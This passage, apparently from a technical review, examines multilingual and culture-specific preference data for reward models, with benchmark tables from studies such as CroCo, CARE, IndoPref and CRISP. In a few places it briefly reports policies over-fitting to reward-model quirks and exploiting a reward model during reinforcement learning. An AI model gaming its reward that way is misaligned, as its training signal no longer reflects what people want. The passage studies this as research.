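| Target language | English | 82.0% → 87.5% | 87.6% → 89.2% |
| Target language | Target language | 75.9% → 85.5% | 82.5% → 87.7% |

Before training, the models performed much worse when reasoning in the target language than in English, particularly the small model. Training reduced the gap to less than two points, and the language of the instructions no longer affected performance. The improvement extended to languages missing from the training data. On INCLUDE questions in Telugu, Albanian, Malayalam and Nepali, the 4B model's accuracy when reasoning in the target language rose from 38.8% to 54.4%.

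One version of the training data contained reasoning that GPT-OSS-120B wrote directly in the target language, and another contained its English reasoning translated into that language. On M-RewardBench, a translated benchmark, the 4B model did equally well with both. On the INCLUDE questions in the four unseen languages, it scored 54.4% with original reasoning and 40.2% with translated reasoning. As in Pombal and colleagues' experiment, the translated benchmark did not reveal the harm from translated training data.

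Reward models are still slightly more accurate when they reason in English. Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated the models' target-language reasoning from 1 to 3, and several preferred it to reasoning in English. They gave the trained 14B model 2.78 for factual correctness, compared with 2.06 for Qwen3-14B. A team in Jakarta that wants local reviewers to check a reward model's verdicts might reasonably give up a point or two of accuracy to get explanations in Indonesian.

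## Aligning a model in one language with a reward model from another

A reward model's accuracy at ranking Spanish answers may not predict whether it will improve a Spanish policy. Wu and colleagues tested for improvement directly. They used reward models trained in one language to align policies that generate text in another, then had people and language models compare the policies' answers from before and after alignment.

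The study by Wu and colleagues also comes closer to testing native preference data than that of Hong and colleagues. Its same-language reward models learned from people's judgements of text in that language, whereas Hong and colleagues' target-language reward models learned from machine-translated English pairs.

### Reward models for six languages

For summarisation, the researchers used Seahorse, a dataset in which people judged summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. These reward models learned from one good-or-bad verdict per summary rather than from preference pairs, though like models trained on pairs, they output one number per answer. For dialogue, they used OpenAssistant's ranked conversations in English, Spanish and Russian.

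The researchers trained a separate reward model for each language and tried each one on policies in every language, which gives 36 combinations for summarisation and nine for dialogue. The policies were small models, mT5-XL (3.7 billion parameters) for summarisation and PaLM-2-XXS for dialogue, that had already learned the task from examples in their own language. They were then aligned with best-of-64 or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning worked poorly on the dialogue data, so the dialogue results below come from best-of-64.

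The outcome is a win rate, meaning how often a judge prefers the aligned policy's answer to one from the same policy before alignment. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. Two language models, PaLM-2-L and GPT-4, judged answers in every language, but human judges, who described themselves as native or advanced speakers, covered only English and Spanish.

### Human verdicts in English and Spanish

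The table shows how often people preferred the aligned policy's summaries.

| Language of the reward model | English, best-of-n | English, reinforcement learning | Spanish, best-of-n | Spanish, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.0% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| English | 60.9% | 61.4% | 67.4% | 65.9% |
| Spanish | 62.6% | 58.7% | 69.0% | 62.7% |
| Russian | 51.9% | 61.9% | 63.4% | 60.6% |
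| Turkish | 61.8% | 63.3% | 66.3% | 64.9% |
| Vietnamese | 52.3% | 66.2% | 61.2% | 64.7% |

Every reward model improved the summaries, including those trained without any judgments of summaries in the policy's language. It is less clear whether a same-language reward model works better. With best-of-n, it beat the average reward model transferred from another language by 3.0 points in English and 4.5 in Spanish, but with reinforcement learning it trailed by about 1.5 points in both. These differences could easily be due to chance, since each best-of-n figure comes from about 100 comparisons and each reinforcement learning figure from about 250, which gives 95% intervals of roughly ±10 and ±6 points.

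The paper's headline figure, that people preferred the aligned model in more than 70% of cases, comes from using a Spanish reward model to align an English dialogue policy (71.4%). Developers more often need the reverse. When an English reward model guided a Spanish policy, people preferred the result only 52.0% of the time, compared with 56.4% for a Spanish reward model. With PaLM-2-L as the judge, the rates were higher, at 65.0% for the English reward model and 62.4% for the Spanish one. The human sample is too small to show which reward model works better, but it offers little support for using English preferences in Spanish conversation.

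### What the model judges preferred

The model judges favoured English reward models much more consistently. In best-of-64 summarisation, PaLM-2-L preferred the policy guided by the English reward model in all six languages. The next table compares three sources of ratings for the five languages other than English.

| Language of the policy | Ratings in that language | English ratings | English ratings, machine-translated |
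|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3% | 56.4% | 47.9% |
| Spanish | 62.4% | 66.1% | 63.3% |
| Russian | 63.6% | 70.7% | 64.9% |
| Turkish | 60.4% | 67.2% | 64.5% |
| Vietnamese | 58.0% | 63.1% | 53.1% |

The reward model trained on English ratings did better than those trained on same-language ratings by 5.4 points on average, and judgments from GPT-4 and PaLM-2-L agreed in all five languages. But the English reward model was trained on 14,031 ratings, and the others on between 7,679 and 8,741. Leaving English out gives a fairer comparison, because the other five datasets are close in size. Among those languages, the average win rate was 59.6% with a reward model from another language and 59.3% with one from the policy's own language, so the raters' language hardly mattered for these summaries.

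The researchers also trained a reward model on the English and German ratings together. With PaLM-2-L as the judge, it scored 56.6% on German summaries, compared with 56.4% for English ratings alone, so adding more than 8,000 German ratings made almost no measured difference.

Data sizes differ even more in dialogue, where the English reward model had 22,076 pairs and the Russian one had 2,627. The English model's lead on Russian conversation (59.6% against 52.5%) is therefore poor evidence that English preferences suit Russian speakers.

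Direct transfer also beat translate-train, by 58.8% to 57.5% across the 30 cross-language combinations. About three quarters of that difference comes from the five combinations with English as the source. Direct transfer led by an average of 6.0 points in those five, but by only about 0.4 points in the other 25. A developer with English ratings should probably use them untranslated, as Hong and colleagues' results also suggest, but the advantage over translation is not general.

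Wu and colleagues could not find a rule for choosing the source language. Neither the amount of each language in mT5's pretraining data nor grammatical similarity predicted which reward models would transfer well. With reinforcement learning, the Vietnamese reward model improved English summaries the most, although the two languages are unrelated.

### The over-fitting hypothesis

In five of the six languages, all except Russian, the same-language reward model was the most accurate at predicting human ratings. For example, on held-out ratings of Spanish summaries, the Spanish reward model was right 72.3% of the time and the English one 67.9%. Yet higher accuracy did not produce better policies, at least according to the model judges.

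Wu and colleagues suggest that a policy can over-fit to the quirks of a reward model in its own language. For example, if the Turkish ratings happen to favour summaries containing a certain phrase, the Turkish reward model may learn to reward that phrase, and best-of-64 will then pick Turkish summaries that contain it, whether or not they are good. A reward model trained on German ratings may have learned a similar preference for a German phrase, but a Turkish policy almost never writes German, so that preference rarely affects which summary is picked.

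To test this, the researchers used a bag-of-words model, a linear regression that gives each word one weight and ignores word order, to predict each reward model's scores from word counts alone. If a reward model relied on the presence of certain words, the regression would predict its scores well. The regression explained 65% of the variation in scores when the reward model scored its own language and 63% when it scored another.

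A difference of two percentage points is weak support for the hypothesis. Word counts predict most of the variation in both cases, so transferred reward models seem to depend on vocabulary almost as much as same-language ones. A reward model may also react more strongly to words in its own language because it has learned which ones mark a good summary, which would be a strength. The researchers' check for over-optimisation also fits the hypothesis poorly. They found no clear relationship between how far a policy had moved from its starting point and its win rate, and concluded that they saw no over-optimisation.

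The use of models as judges may also explain the pattern. If Turkish raters' preferences differ from PaLM-2-L's judgements, a reward model trained on their ratings will predict those ratings well and still lead to summaries that PaLM-2-L judges to be worse. PaLM-2-L agreed with individual people about as often as people agreed with one another, but this was only around two thirds of the time, so it could still have a consistent bias. In Spanish best-of-n summarisation, people slightly preferred the results of the Spanish reward model (69.0% to 67.4%), while PaLM-2-L preferred those of the English one. Turkish and Vietnamese speakers would have to judge the summaries in their languages to show which explanation is right.

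### CroCo's preference pairs

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott applied the idea to newer models in May 2026. Their method, CroCo, uses a reward model trained on English to label preference pairs in other languages, then trains the policy on those pairs with DPO. They tested two policies, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B, in English, Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

The researchers took 20,000 English prompts, mostly about coding, reasoning, mathematics and general chat, and machine-translated them. For each prompt in each language, the policy wrote 64 answers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the classifier with English preference data and a multilingual base model, scored them. If μ is the mean of the 64 scores and σ their standard deviation, the pair consists of

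chosen = the answer with the highest score,

rejected = the answer whose score is closest to μ − 2σ.

Suppose the scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3, so the target score for the rejected answer is −2. If the best answer scores 10.1 and the three worst score −3.6, −2.3 and −0.9, the method pairs the best answer with the one at −2.3, which is closest to the target. It doesn't use the answer at −3.6 because earlier work in English found that the very worst answers make less useful training examples.

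Constant score offsets between languages do not affect this rule, because the mean and the target shift with the scores. Doubling all the scores would not change the pair either.

In the multilingual runs, however, the chosen and rejected answers could be in different languages, so an offset between languages could affect which one scores higher. The researchers found that EuroLLM's average scores differed by at most 0.9 points between the seven languages, while the standard deviation was about 6, so the effect was probably small. It could be larger in languages such as Greek and Hebrew, where *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* found bigger offsets for other classifiers.

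### CroCo's results by language

Two language models compared each policy with its original version on m-ArenaHard, a set of open-ended prompts about coding, creative writing and mathematics. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length and come from policies trained on all seven languages.

| Language | EuroLLM-9B, Qwen3.6 judging | EuroLLM-9B, Magistral judging | aya-3B, Qwen3.6 judging | aya-3B, Magistral judging |
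|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 53.8% | 51.1% | 61.0% | 49.3% |
| Dutch | 58.4% | 55.2% | 66.3% | 53.7% |
| English | 54.9% | 56.9% | 55.5% | 47.4% |
| French | 58.3% | 54.4% | 60.1% | 53.5% |
| German | 56.8% | 54.7% | 62.0% | 53.3% |
| Italian | 54.5% | 53.9% | 60.7% | 50.4% |
| Spanish | 57.0% | 53.0% | 61.3% | 54.9% |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B preferred the trained policy in every language. Magistral-Small, a model from the French company Mistral, judged the gains to be smaller in nearly every case and preferred the original aya-3B in English and Danish.

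Magistral is a less accurate judge than Qwen3.6, scoring 78.9% on M-RewardBench against 90.8%, and random mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%. If those accuracies held here, Magistral's margins over 50% should be about 70% as large as Qwen3.6's. EuroLLM's results fit this, with an average margin of 4.2 points under Magistral and 6.2 under Qwen3.6. For aya-3B, the margins are 1.8 and 11.0, so random mistakes cannot explain the difference. Qwen3.6 may favour the same kinds of response as the reward model, whose base model, Qwen3-8B, comes from the same family. If so, part of aya-3B's apparent improvement would reflect preferences common to Qwen models.

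Zhang, Basirat and Elliott acknowledge that no native speakers judged these answers and that they did not measure how well the reward model ranks answers in each language. Whitehouse and colleagues had native speakers check a similar experiment, and the speakers found less than half the improvement that an automatic judge reported.

The researchers also trained EuroLLM separately in Irish, Maltese, Welsh and Galician. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, the trained policy beat the original in all four languages, with the highest win rates in Galician and Welsh, followed by Maltese and Irish. It also beat policies trained only on translated answers or only on the highest-scoring ones. Gains were less consistent against Gemma 3 12B, a stronger model, and the paper reports an improvement in only two of the four languages.

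These four languages are the study's most interesting test of transfer but the hardest to interpret, because M-RewardBench covers none of them. The accuracy figures that justify the choice of reward model and judges therefore do not apply. If Qwen3.6 cannot distinguish natural Irish from clumsy Irish, it could prefer the trained policy for its better structure or fuller explanations even if the policy's Irish had become worse.

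### Knowledge tests and simpler training methods

CroCo had little effect on scores on EuroEval, a collection of European-language tests of reading, knowledge and reasoning. After multilingual training, EuroLLM's average scores rose by 0.3 to 1.2 points in five of the seven languages, did not change in Dutch and fell by 1.3 points in Italian. For aya-3B, the paper's text reports gains in 11 of 14 settings, but its results table shows gains in seven, none larger than 0.6 points.

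The largest EuroLLM gain, 3.6 points from training on Italian alone, comes almost entirely from one of the three Italian tests and disappears in the multilingual run. These results show that preference training did not damage the models' knowledge but provide little evidence that it improved anything.

Training on single answers did lower EuroEval scores, by up to 11.3 points when the policies were trained to imitate translated reference answers in all seven languages. Imitating only the answers with the highest reward scores did less harm to EuroLLM but still lowered aya-3B's scores in every language. The English reward model was therefore most useful for comparing the policy's own answers.

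On EuroEval, training EuroLLM only on English pairs raised its scores in Danish, German, Spanish, French and Dutch by 0.6 points on average, compared with 0.3 for pairs in each target language. Italian showed the opposite pattern, mostly because of the unstable result above. The researchers did not report the same comparison for open-ended answers, where the language of the training pairs would be more likely to matter.

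### More languages in the policy's training

*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* studies this question on open-ended prompts. It uses one reward model throughout and varies the policy's training languages. The researchers trained Aya 23 8B, which covers 23 languages, on 50,000 prompts in English only, in five languages or in all 23. They used either DPO or RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained and original policies. The table gives the win rate minus the loss rate across all 23 languages, because the judge could also declare a tie.

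| Languages of the training prompts | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| English | +2.7 points | +7.5 points |
| Five languages | +4.7 points | +18.6 points |
| All 23 languages | +9.9 points | +16.0 points |

Training on English alone improved the policy somewhat in other languages, but adding four more languages improved it much more. With reinforcement learning on five languages, the policy gained 19.4 points in the 18 languages it had not trained on, compared with 7.3 points in unseen languages after training on English alone. A developer who has only an English reward model should therefore still collect or translate prompts in several languages.

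The experiment does not show which language the preferences should come from. Cohere supplied the reward model, and the paper does not state which languages the reward model's training data covered. In each non-English DPO pair, a model wrote one answer directly in that language, and the other was a machine translation of an English answer. The translated answer was rejected 91% of the time, so the policy may mainly have learned to avoid sounding translated.

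When the researchers used 230,000 prompts in 23 languages, reinforcement learning made the policy much worse after half a pass through the data. They suspect the policy had found languages or prompts on which the reward model was easy to exploit. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott saw no benefit from having their reward model score new answers during training instead of labelling a fixed set beforehand, though they tested this only in Danish.

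### Taking the reward from an English-aligned model

A developer may not need a separate reward model. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, took a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO on English UltraFeedback pairs and used its implicit reward to judge answers in other languages.

Yang and colleagues scored Spanish answers as replies to the English version of the prompt rather than the Spanish one, with an added instruction to answer only in Spanish. With the prompt in English, at least half of the conversation resembles the data from which the model learned its preferences. They also subtracted a penalty for length, because implicit rewards tend to favour long answers.

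The researchers checked the scores against GPT-4o's choices on 100 pairs per language. The table averages the results for Spanish, Russian, German and French.

| Method of scoring | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| English prompt, original answer | 65% |
| Prompt and answer in the same language | 56% |
| English prompt, answer translated into English | 47% |
| Separate reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 62% |

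Translating the answers into English made the scores useless, perhaps because translation removed the differences in quality between answers. The English-prompt method did about as well as the separate reward model, which the paper describes as trained on natural multilingual preferences. But most early Chatbot Arena votes were in English, so this result doesn't show how the method compares with using native preference data for Spanish or Russian.

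Yang and colleagues used the scores to choose the best and worst of ten answers to each of 3,000 translated prompts, trained the policy on those pairs, and repeated the process once. Across the four languages and English, the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 13.7% to 26.4%. The answers also became a third longer. Adjusted for length, the win rate still rose from 12.3% to 18.2%.

In a separate run on lower-resource languages, the win rate rose from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. These figures are not adjusted for length, and language models again did all the judging.

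### Conditions for successful transfer

Transfer depends first on how well the policy already writes the target language. Wu and colleagues repeated their summarisation test with machine-translated English examples in place of native ones for the initial training. With the English reward model and best-of-64, the win rate in Turkish fell from 67.2% to 47.1%, so the aligned policy was slightly worse than an unaligned one trained on real Turkish summaries. Choosing the best of 64 answers does not help much if they are all poor.

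Translation errors caused only part of the loss. Translating the Turkish examples into English and back, which adds errors but keeps the original content, gave a win rate of 61.7%. Most of the remaining gap probably came from differences between the English and Turkish source texts, such as news reports and how-to guides. The translated examples did no harm in Turkish with reinforcement learning, which can change how the policy writes.

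*Language Chain in Alignment* provides similar evidence about the strength of the base model. It trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with DPO on English preference pairs and their translations. Compared with the same models before preference training, all three improved in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean but got worse in Swahili and Bengali, where their length-adjusted win rates were between 25% and 46%. A method that also ranks answers across languages, placing a good answer in the target language above a good English one, raised Llama 3's win rate to 62% in Swahili and 54% in Bengali. Llama 2, the older model, stayed below 50% in both.

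Llama 3 also improved in Swahili and Bengali in Yang and colleagues' experiment. One difference is that they trained the policy on its own answers, not on translations of other models' answers. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott argue that using the policy's own answers is essential, because EuroLLM gained less when it trained on answers written by aya-3B. But the average gains from multilingual training on EuroEval were only about 0.4 and 0.2 points, and aya-3B's answers are weaker, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of training a model on its own answers.

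The reward model should also compare answers in the same language, or the developer should correct its scores first, as Guo and colleagues do. The language of the prompt matters as well. In CroCo's results, when the prompt matched the language of the rejected answer instead of the chosen one, EuroLLM's score in French fell 4.7 points below its starting level because the policy was learning to prefer answers in the wrong language.

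Finally, transfer works only if speakers of the two languages largely agree on what makes an answer good, and these studies hardly test whether they do. Wu and colleagues' main task was summarisation, where readers everywhere want the important facts without mistakes. CroCo's open-ended test covers coding, creative writing and mathematics. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* deliberately leaves cultural and geographic references out of its test prompts, and Yang and colleagues leave cultural alignment to future work. A policy could learn English speakers' preferences about how to console someone without losing points on most of these tests.

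## What native and culture-specific preference data add

When people in different cultures want different things from an answer, a developer needs preferences from the relevant culture. Researchers have obtained these from native speakers, surveys and language models.

In *CARE*, Chinese, Arab and Japanese annotators rated answers to questions about their cultures. In *INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025), Indonesians judged answers to Indonesian prompts. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal and colleagues used language models to turn survey answers into preference pairs. In *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a language model made the judgements itself.

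| Dataset | Who supplied the preferences | Size | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | native speakers | 3,490 questions, about 31,700 answers | Arabic, Chinese, Japanese |
| IndoPref | native speakers | 4,099 pairs | Indonesian |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | fluent speakers working for a vendor | 8,063 samples | 13 languages |
| PLURAL | survey respondents, through models that wrote the pairs | about 500,000 pairs | English |
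| CRISP | a model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 3,521 training scenarios, up to eight pairs each | English |

### Chinese, Arab and Japanese judgements

Most of CARE's questions come from existing collections, which the researchers filtered by hand. Few of the original questions were about culture. In Aya, a large dataset that people wrote in their own languages, only 457 of 14,210 Arabic questions qualified. Questions about everyday customs were especially scarce, so international students wrote 646 new ones, taking ideas from social media posts about culture shock.

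Nine language models answered each question, and native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 10 for how well they met local expectations. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators did most of the rating. The Chinese and Arab annotators were university students who earned $18 an hour, and the Japanese annotators were working people with degrees and experience abroad. A second group rated answers to a sample of 75 questions each and agreed closely with the first (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84 to 0.92).

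The agreement is this close partly because the researchers left out contentious questions, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified. They kept questions such as whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, for which the reference answer is that some do and many don't. CARE therefore records how well an answer describes a culture more than which values its members hold.

The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question and trained policies on the pairs with DPO, without a separate reward model. They used 1,513 pairs in Chinese, 644 in Arabic and 757 in Japanese. The policies then answered 150 other questions per culture, and GPT-4o compared their answers with human reference answers and scored them from 1 to 10. Its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with native annotators' ratings. The table shows average scores before and after training.

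| Policy | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

*CARE* concludes that preference training improves models that already have knowledge of a culture and does little for those that lack it. Mistral started low in Chinese and gained little, which fits this conclusion, but Llama started almost as low and gained the most of any model.

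The result for Swallow, a family of models with extra training on Japanese text, is better evidence that knowledge comes first. The Swallow version of Llama scored 5.69 in Japanese, compared with 2.63 for ordinary Llama, and CARE's pairs then raised it to 6.01. The extra Japanese training, which included instructions as well as plain text, raised the score about six times as much as CARE's pairs raised ordinary Llama's.

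Training on a quarter of the Chinese pairs, about 380, raised scores, and more pairs raised them further. The paper's introduction mentions a 74% improvement from a quarter of the data. None of the four policies above gained more than 29% even from all of it, so the 74% probably comes from one of the smaller models in the same experiment. For some models, a prompt works as well as training. A role-play prompt alone raised Qwen's Chinese score to 7.94, higher than training on CARE's pairs did, although it slightly lowered Gemma's.

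Native speakers are also more useful for some questions than for others. Chinese annotators said they knew 96% of the answers about social norms and 100% of those about everyday knowledge without looking anything up, but only 50% of those about named things, such as particular dishes or places. Japanese annotators said they knew only 17% of the answers about named things. In Chinese and Arabic, web pages gave much better answers about named things than about norms. Annotators' time is probably best spent on manners and habits, which people know but rarely write down.

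### Local questions or local judges

CARE differs from ordinary translated data in both its judges, who are native speakers, and its questions, which are about their culture. The Chinese results help separate the effects of these two differences, because the researchers also trained the policies on translated UltraFeedback pairs and on the Chinese pairs in HelpSteer3, where fluent speakers judged answers to general questions.

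| Policy | Before training | Translated UltraFeedback (about 1,700 pairs) | HelpSteer3 (about 1,100 pairs) | CARE (1,513 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.13 | 6.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.00 | 7.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 | 4.16 | 3.28 | 4.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.69 | 3.61 |

On average, CARE's pairs raised scores by 0.48 points and the translated pairs by 0.08. HelpSteer3's pairs lowered scores by 0.25, although people had judged them in Chinese. Local questions therefore seem to matter more than local judges. However, the test favours CARE because the test questions come from the same sources as CARE's training questions. Training on CARE also improved most results on the outside tests BLEnD and INCLUDE, but not on the Arabic part of INCLUDE.

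Translated data did much better in Arabic. UltraFeedback pairs raised the average score by 0.34 points, compared with 0.45 for CARE's data, though there were three times as many UltraFeedback pairs. *CARE* emphasises that its data beat general datasets 3 to 17 times as large, which is true on average in Arabic and Japanese, but the Chinese datasets were similar in size.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of pairs fixed and changed only which cultures the questions were about. On Chinese and Arab culture, Llama did worst after training on questions about foreign cultures, better after training on questions about the local one, and best after training on an even mixture of the two. Local content alone does not easily explain why the mixture did best. Perhaps contrasting examples help a model learn which customs belong to which culture.

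### A reward model trained on 13 languages

HelpSteer3 tests more directly how human judgements in other languages affect a reward model. Wang and colleagues trained one classifier on the dataset's multilingual part, one on its English parts and one on everything, all starting from Llama-3.3-70B. They evaluated the classifiers on RM-Bench, where many rejected answers contain subtle errors, and on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise correct answers to difficult questions.

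| Training data | RM-Bench, all | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English parts | 79.9% | 92.1% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| Multilingual part | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| All parts | 78.5% | 89.4% | 71.9% | 68.9% |

In the hard pairs, the wrong answer is longer or has more formatting than the right one. When both answers were short, the specialised classifier trained on English was 84.6% accurate and the one trained on other languages was 84.7% accurate. When only the wrong answer was long, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English-trained classifier and 78.3% for the other.

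The reward model trained on the multilingual data was therefore less likely to be misled by length. Language may not be the reason, because the multilingual and English parts also differed in vendor, prompts and answer length. Answers averaged 1,157 characters in the multilingual part and about 1,700 or more in the English parts. Any of these differences could have changed how much length influenced the judgements.

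The lower length bias did not lead to a better policy. Reinforcement learning with the English-trained classifier raised Llama's score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8. Arena Hard is an English test, and Wang and colleagues' main results include no tests in Korean, French or the other languages of the multilingual part. Their experiment shows that multilingual preference data can change how a reward model scores English responses, but not whether it improves judgements in the languages the annotators spoke.

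The classifier did worse on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench when trained on all parts of the data than when trained on the English parts alone. A generative reward model trained on all parts did not have this problem and scored 82.7% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues think writing a critique first helps a model adapt to the different standards in each part.

### Predicting what Indonesians prefer

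IndoPref tests existing reward models on native preferences instead of training new ones. Native speakers wrote or adapted the prompts, which fall into ten categories, from mathematics to creative writing. Five language models answered each prompt. Two groups of annotators rated the answers for relevance and fluency and picked a favourite. The groups agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.97 for relevance and 0.86 for fluency.

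Of the 12 models that Wiyono and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate at 74.3%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 72.4%, R3 14B at 71.9% and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier at 71.7%. R3 learned to judge from English data, yet it scored only 2.4 points below the best model. This is some of the best available evidence that judging skills transfer between languages, because the labels come from Indonesians rather than from a translated English dataset.

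None of the models comes near the 90% that good judges reach on M-RewardBench, but the gap may have causes other than a poor understanding of Indonesia. Answers from five capable models may be closer in quality and so harder to tell apart, and Wiyono and colleagues did not build an English set in the same way for comparison. The annotators also rated relevance and fluency, on which people from different cultures may largely agree, and they came from what the paper describes as a narrow demographic group.

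Translation was by far the hardest category. Six of the 12 models did worse than random guessing, and the best, Skywork, reached 60.9%. By contrast, most models were right around 80% of the time on creative writing and open questions. A developer who relied on the overall average would miss that several of these models are unreliable for choosing between translations.

The language of the judging instructions also mattered. GPT-4.1 fell from 69.8% to 63.5% when Wiyono and colleagues translated its instructions into Indonesian, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by less than half a percentage point.

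### Writing local criteria before a verdict

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* describes Think-as-Locals, a method that uses cultural preferences to train a generative reward model. Before comparing two answers, the model writes down what people in the relevant culture would look for. For a question about condolences in Japan, it might first state how formal the reply should be and what to leave out.

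GRPO trains the model with two rewards. The first is +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The second measures how much the written criteria raise the probability of the correct verdict. For a verdict of one token, it is

criteria reward = log P(correct verdict, given the criteria) − log P(correct verdict, without them).

For longer verdicts, the researchers average this difference over the tokens. If the model gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.6 without criteria and 0.9 after writing them, the criteria reward is log 0.9 − log 0.6, or about 0.41. If the criteria instead lowered the probability to 0.3, the reward would be about −0.69.

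This reward does not depend on whether the criteria are true. A crude generalisation about Arabs would receive the same reward as an accurate one if both supported the labelled answer equally strongly. A developer would need local readers to check the criteria before treating them as knowledge of the culture.

The training data combined HelpSteer3, CARE and a dataset the researchers assembled. The table shows accuracy on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of both M-RewardBench and CARB, the benchmark of cultural knowledge and values.

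| Reward model | M-RewardBench | CARB |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 77.1% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1 7B, original version | 77.8% | 54.6% |
| RM-R1 7B, retrained on comparable data | 79.2% | 75.5% |
| Think-as-Locals 7B | 80.4% | 78.8% |
| Think-as-Locals 32B | 89.5% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, without this training | 92.3% | 76.0% |

Think-as-Locals, with 7 billion parameters, beats a 235-billion-parameter model on CARB, mostly because of its training data. RM-R1, a generative reward model, also reasons before judging but lacks Think-as-Locals' special criteria reward. Retraining RM-R1 on comparable data raised its score by 20.9 points, to within 3.3 points of Think-as-Locals. Think-as-Locals gained 16.2 points over Qwen2.5-7B's starting score, and the data and ordinary reasoning would account for about 12.9 of them.

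The gain on M-RewardBench was only 3.3 points, so the training mostly taught what CARB tests. If the training questions resemble CARB's, part of the improvement on CARB comes from practice on similar material. Written criteria still seem to help a little. After training, the model reacted more when a test changed a cultural fact in an answer and less when it changed only the answer's surface.

### Preferences from a model's scores

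Yuan and colleagues used models at almost every step. They took 1,636 cultural norms from existing collections and had GPT-5.5 write everyday situations that involve these norms without stating them. In one situation, coworkers at a German workplace give a departing employee a gift. The norm is to open it at once in front of the group. An equally polite but wrong answer is to thank everyone warmly and open it later in private.

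Ten models answered each question, and other models wrote extra answers to cover more levels of quality. GPT-5.6 Sol was given the norm and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers turned differences in score into preference pairs and trained two small classifiers on them. The table shows how well these classifiers and some general reward models picked the best of 16 answers. NormCompass is the researchers' own set of 222 situations. CultureForest checks each answer against three cultural norms.

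| Reward model | Parameters | NormCompass (1–5) | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| CRISP | 0.6 billion | 3.87 | 58.9 |
| CRISP | 4 billion | 3.92 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 4 billion | 3.71 | 55.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 3.80 | 56.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1 | 70 billion | 3.83 | 55.4 |

All seven general reward models in the study did worse than random choice on CultureForest, and worse with 16 answers than with eight. They seem to reward some trait that is correlated with breaking local norms, or at least with not addressing them.

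The NormCompass result is partly circular. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the training answers and also graded the final ones, so a reward model that had learned its preferences would do well even if people in the 19 cultures preferred different answers. Two human annotators checked 100 of its scores and agreed with it about as well as with each other (alpha of 0.73 compared with 0.70). But the annotators could also see the norm, so their agreement shows that GPT-5.6 can apply a stated norm. It doesn't show whether Germans, for example, consider the norm correct.

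CultureForest is a stronger test because it uses a separate verifier for grading, though two of the same researchers helped create it. CRISP's lead over random choice is smaller there, at 3.3 points for the larger model.

### The fall on CultureForest

Yuan and colleagues then used the reward models to train policies with GRPO. The next table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. CuSiR is an earlier method whose reward combines cultural, social and politeness scores from a language model. CulShield is a set of yes-or-no questions about cultural knowledge.

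| Reward used in training | NormCompass | CultureForest | CulShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 3.27 | 56.2 | 73.1 |
| Skywork, 4 billion parameters | 3.52 | 24.0 | 76.7 |
| CuSiR | 3.08 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| CRISP, 4 billion parameters | 3.69 | 57.6 | 80.2 |
| CRISP and a reward for identifying the norm | 3.86 | 60.3 | 77.9 |

Training with the general Skywork reward cut the policy's CultureForest score by more than half. The other results don't fit well with the explanation that Skywork misjudges culture and passed its errors on to the policy. The same policy improved on NormCompass and CulShield, so it had not lost its cultural knowledge or its ability to act on it. The CultureForest score also fell just as far with the CuSiR reward, which included a judge that was given the correct norm.

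The score was 24.3 when the researchers counted only valid answers, so bad formatting was not the cause either. Using Skywork for best-of-16 lowered the CultureForest score by only 1.6 points, so Skywork does not strongly favour bad behaviour among the answers that models ordinarily write.

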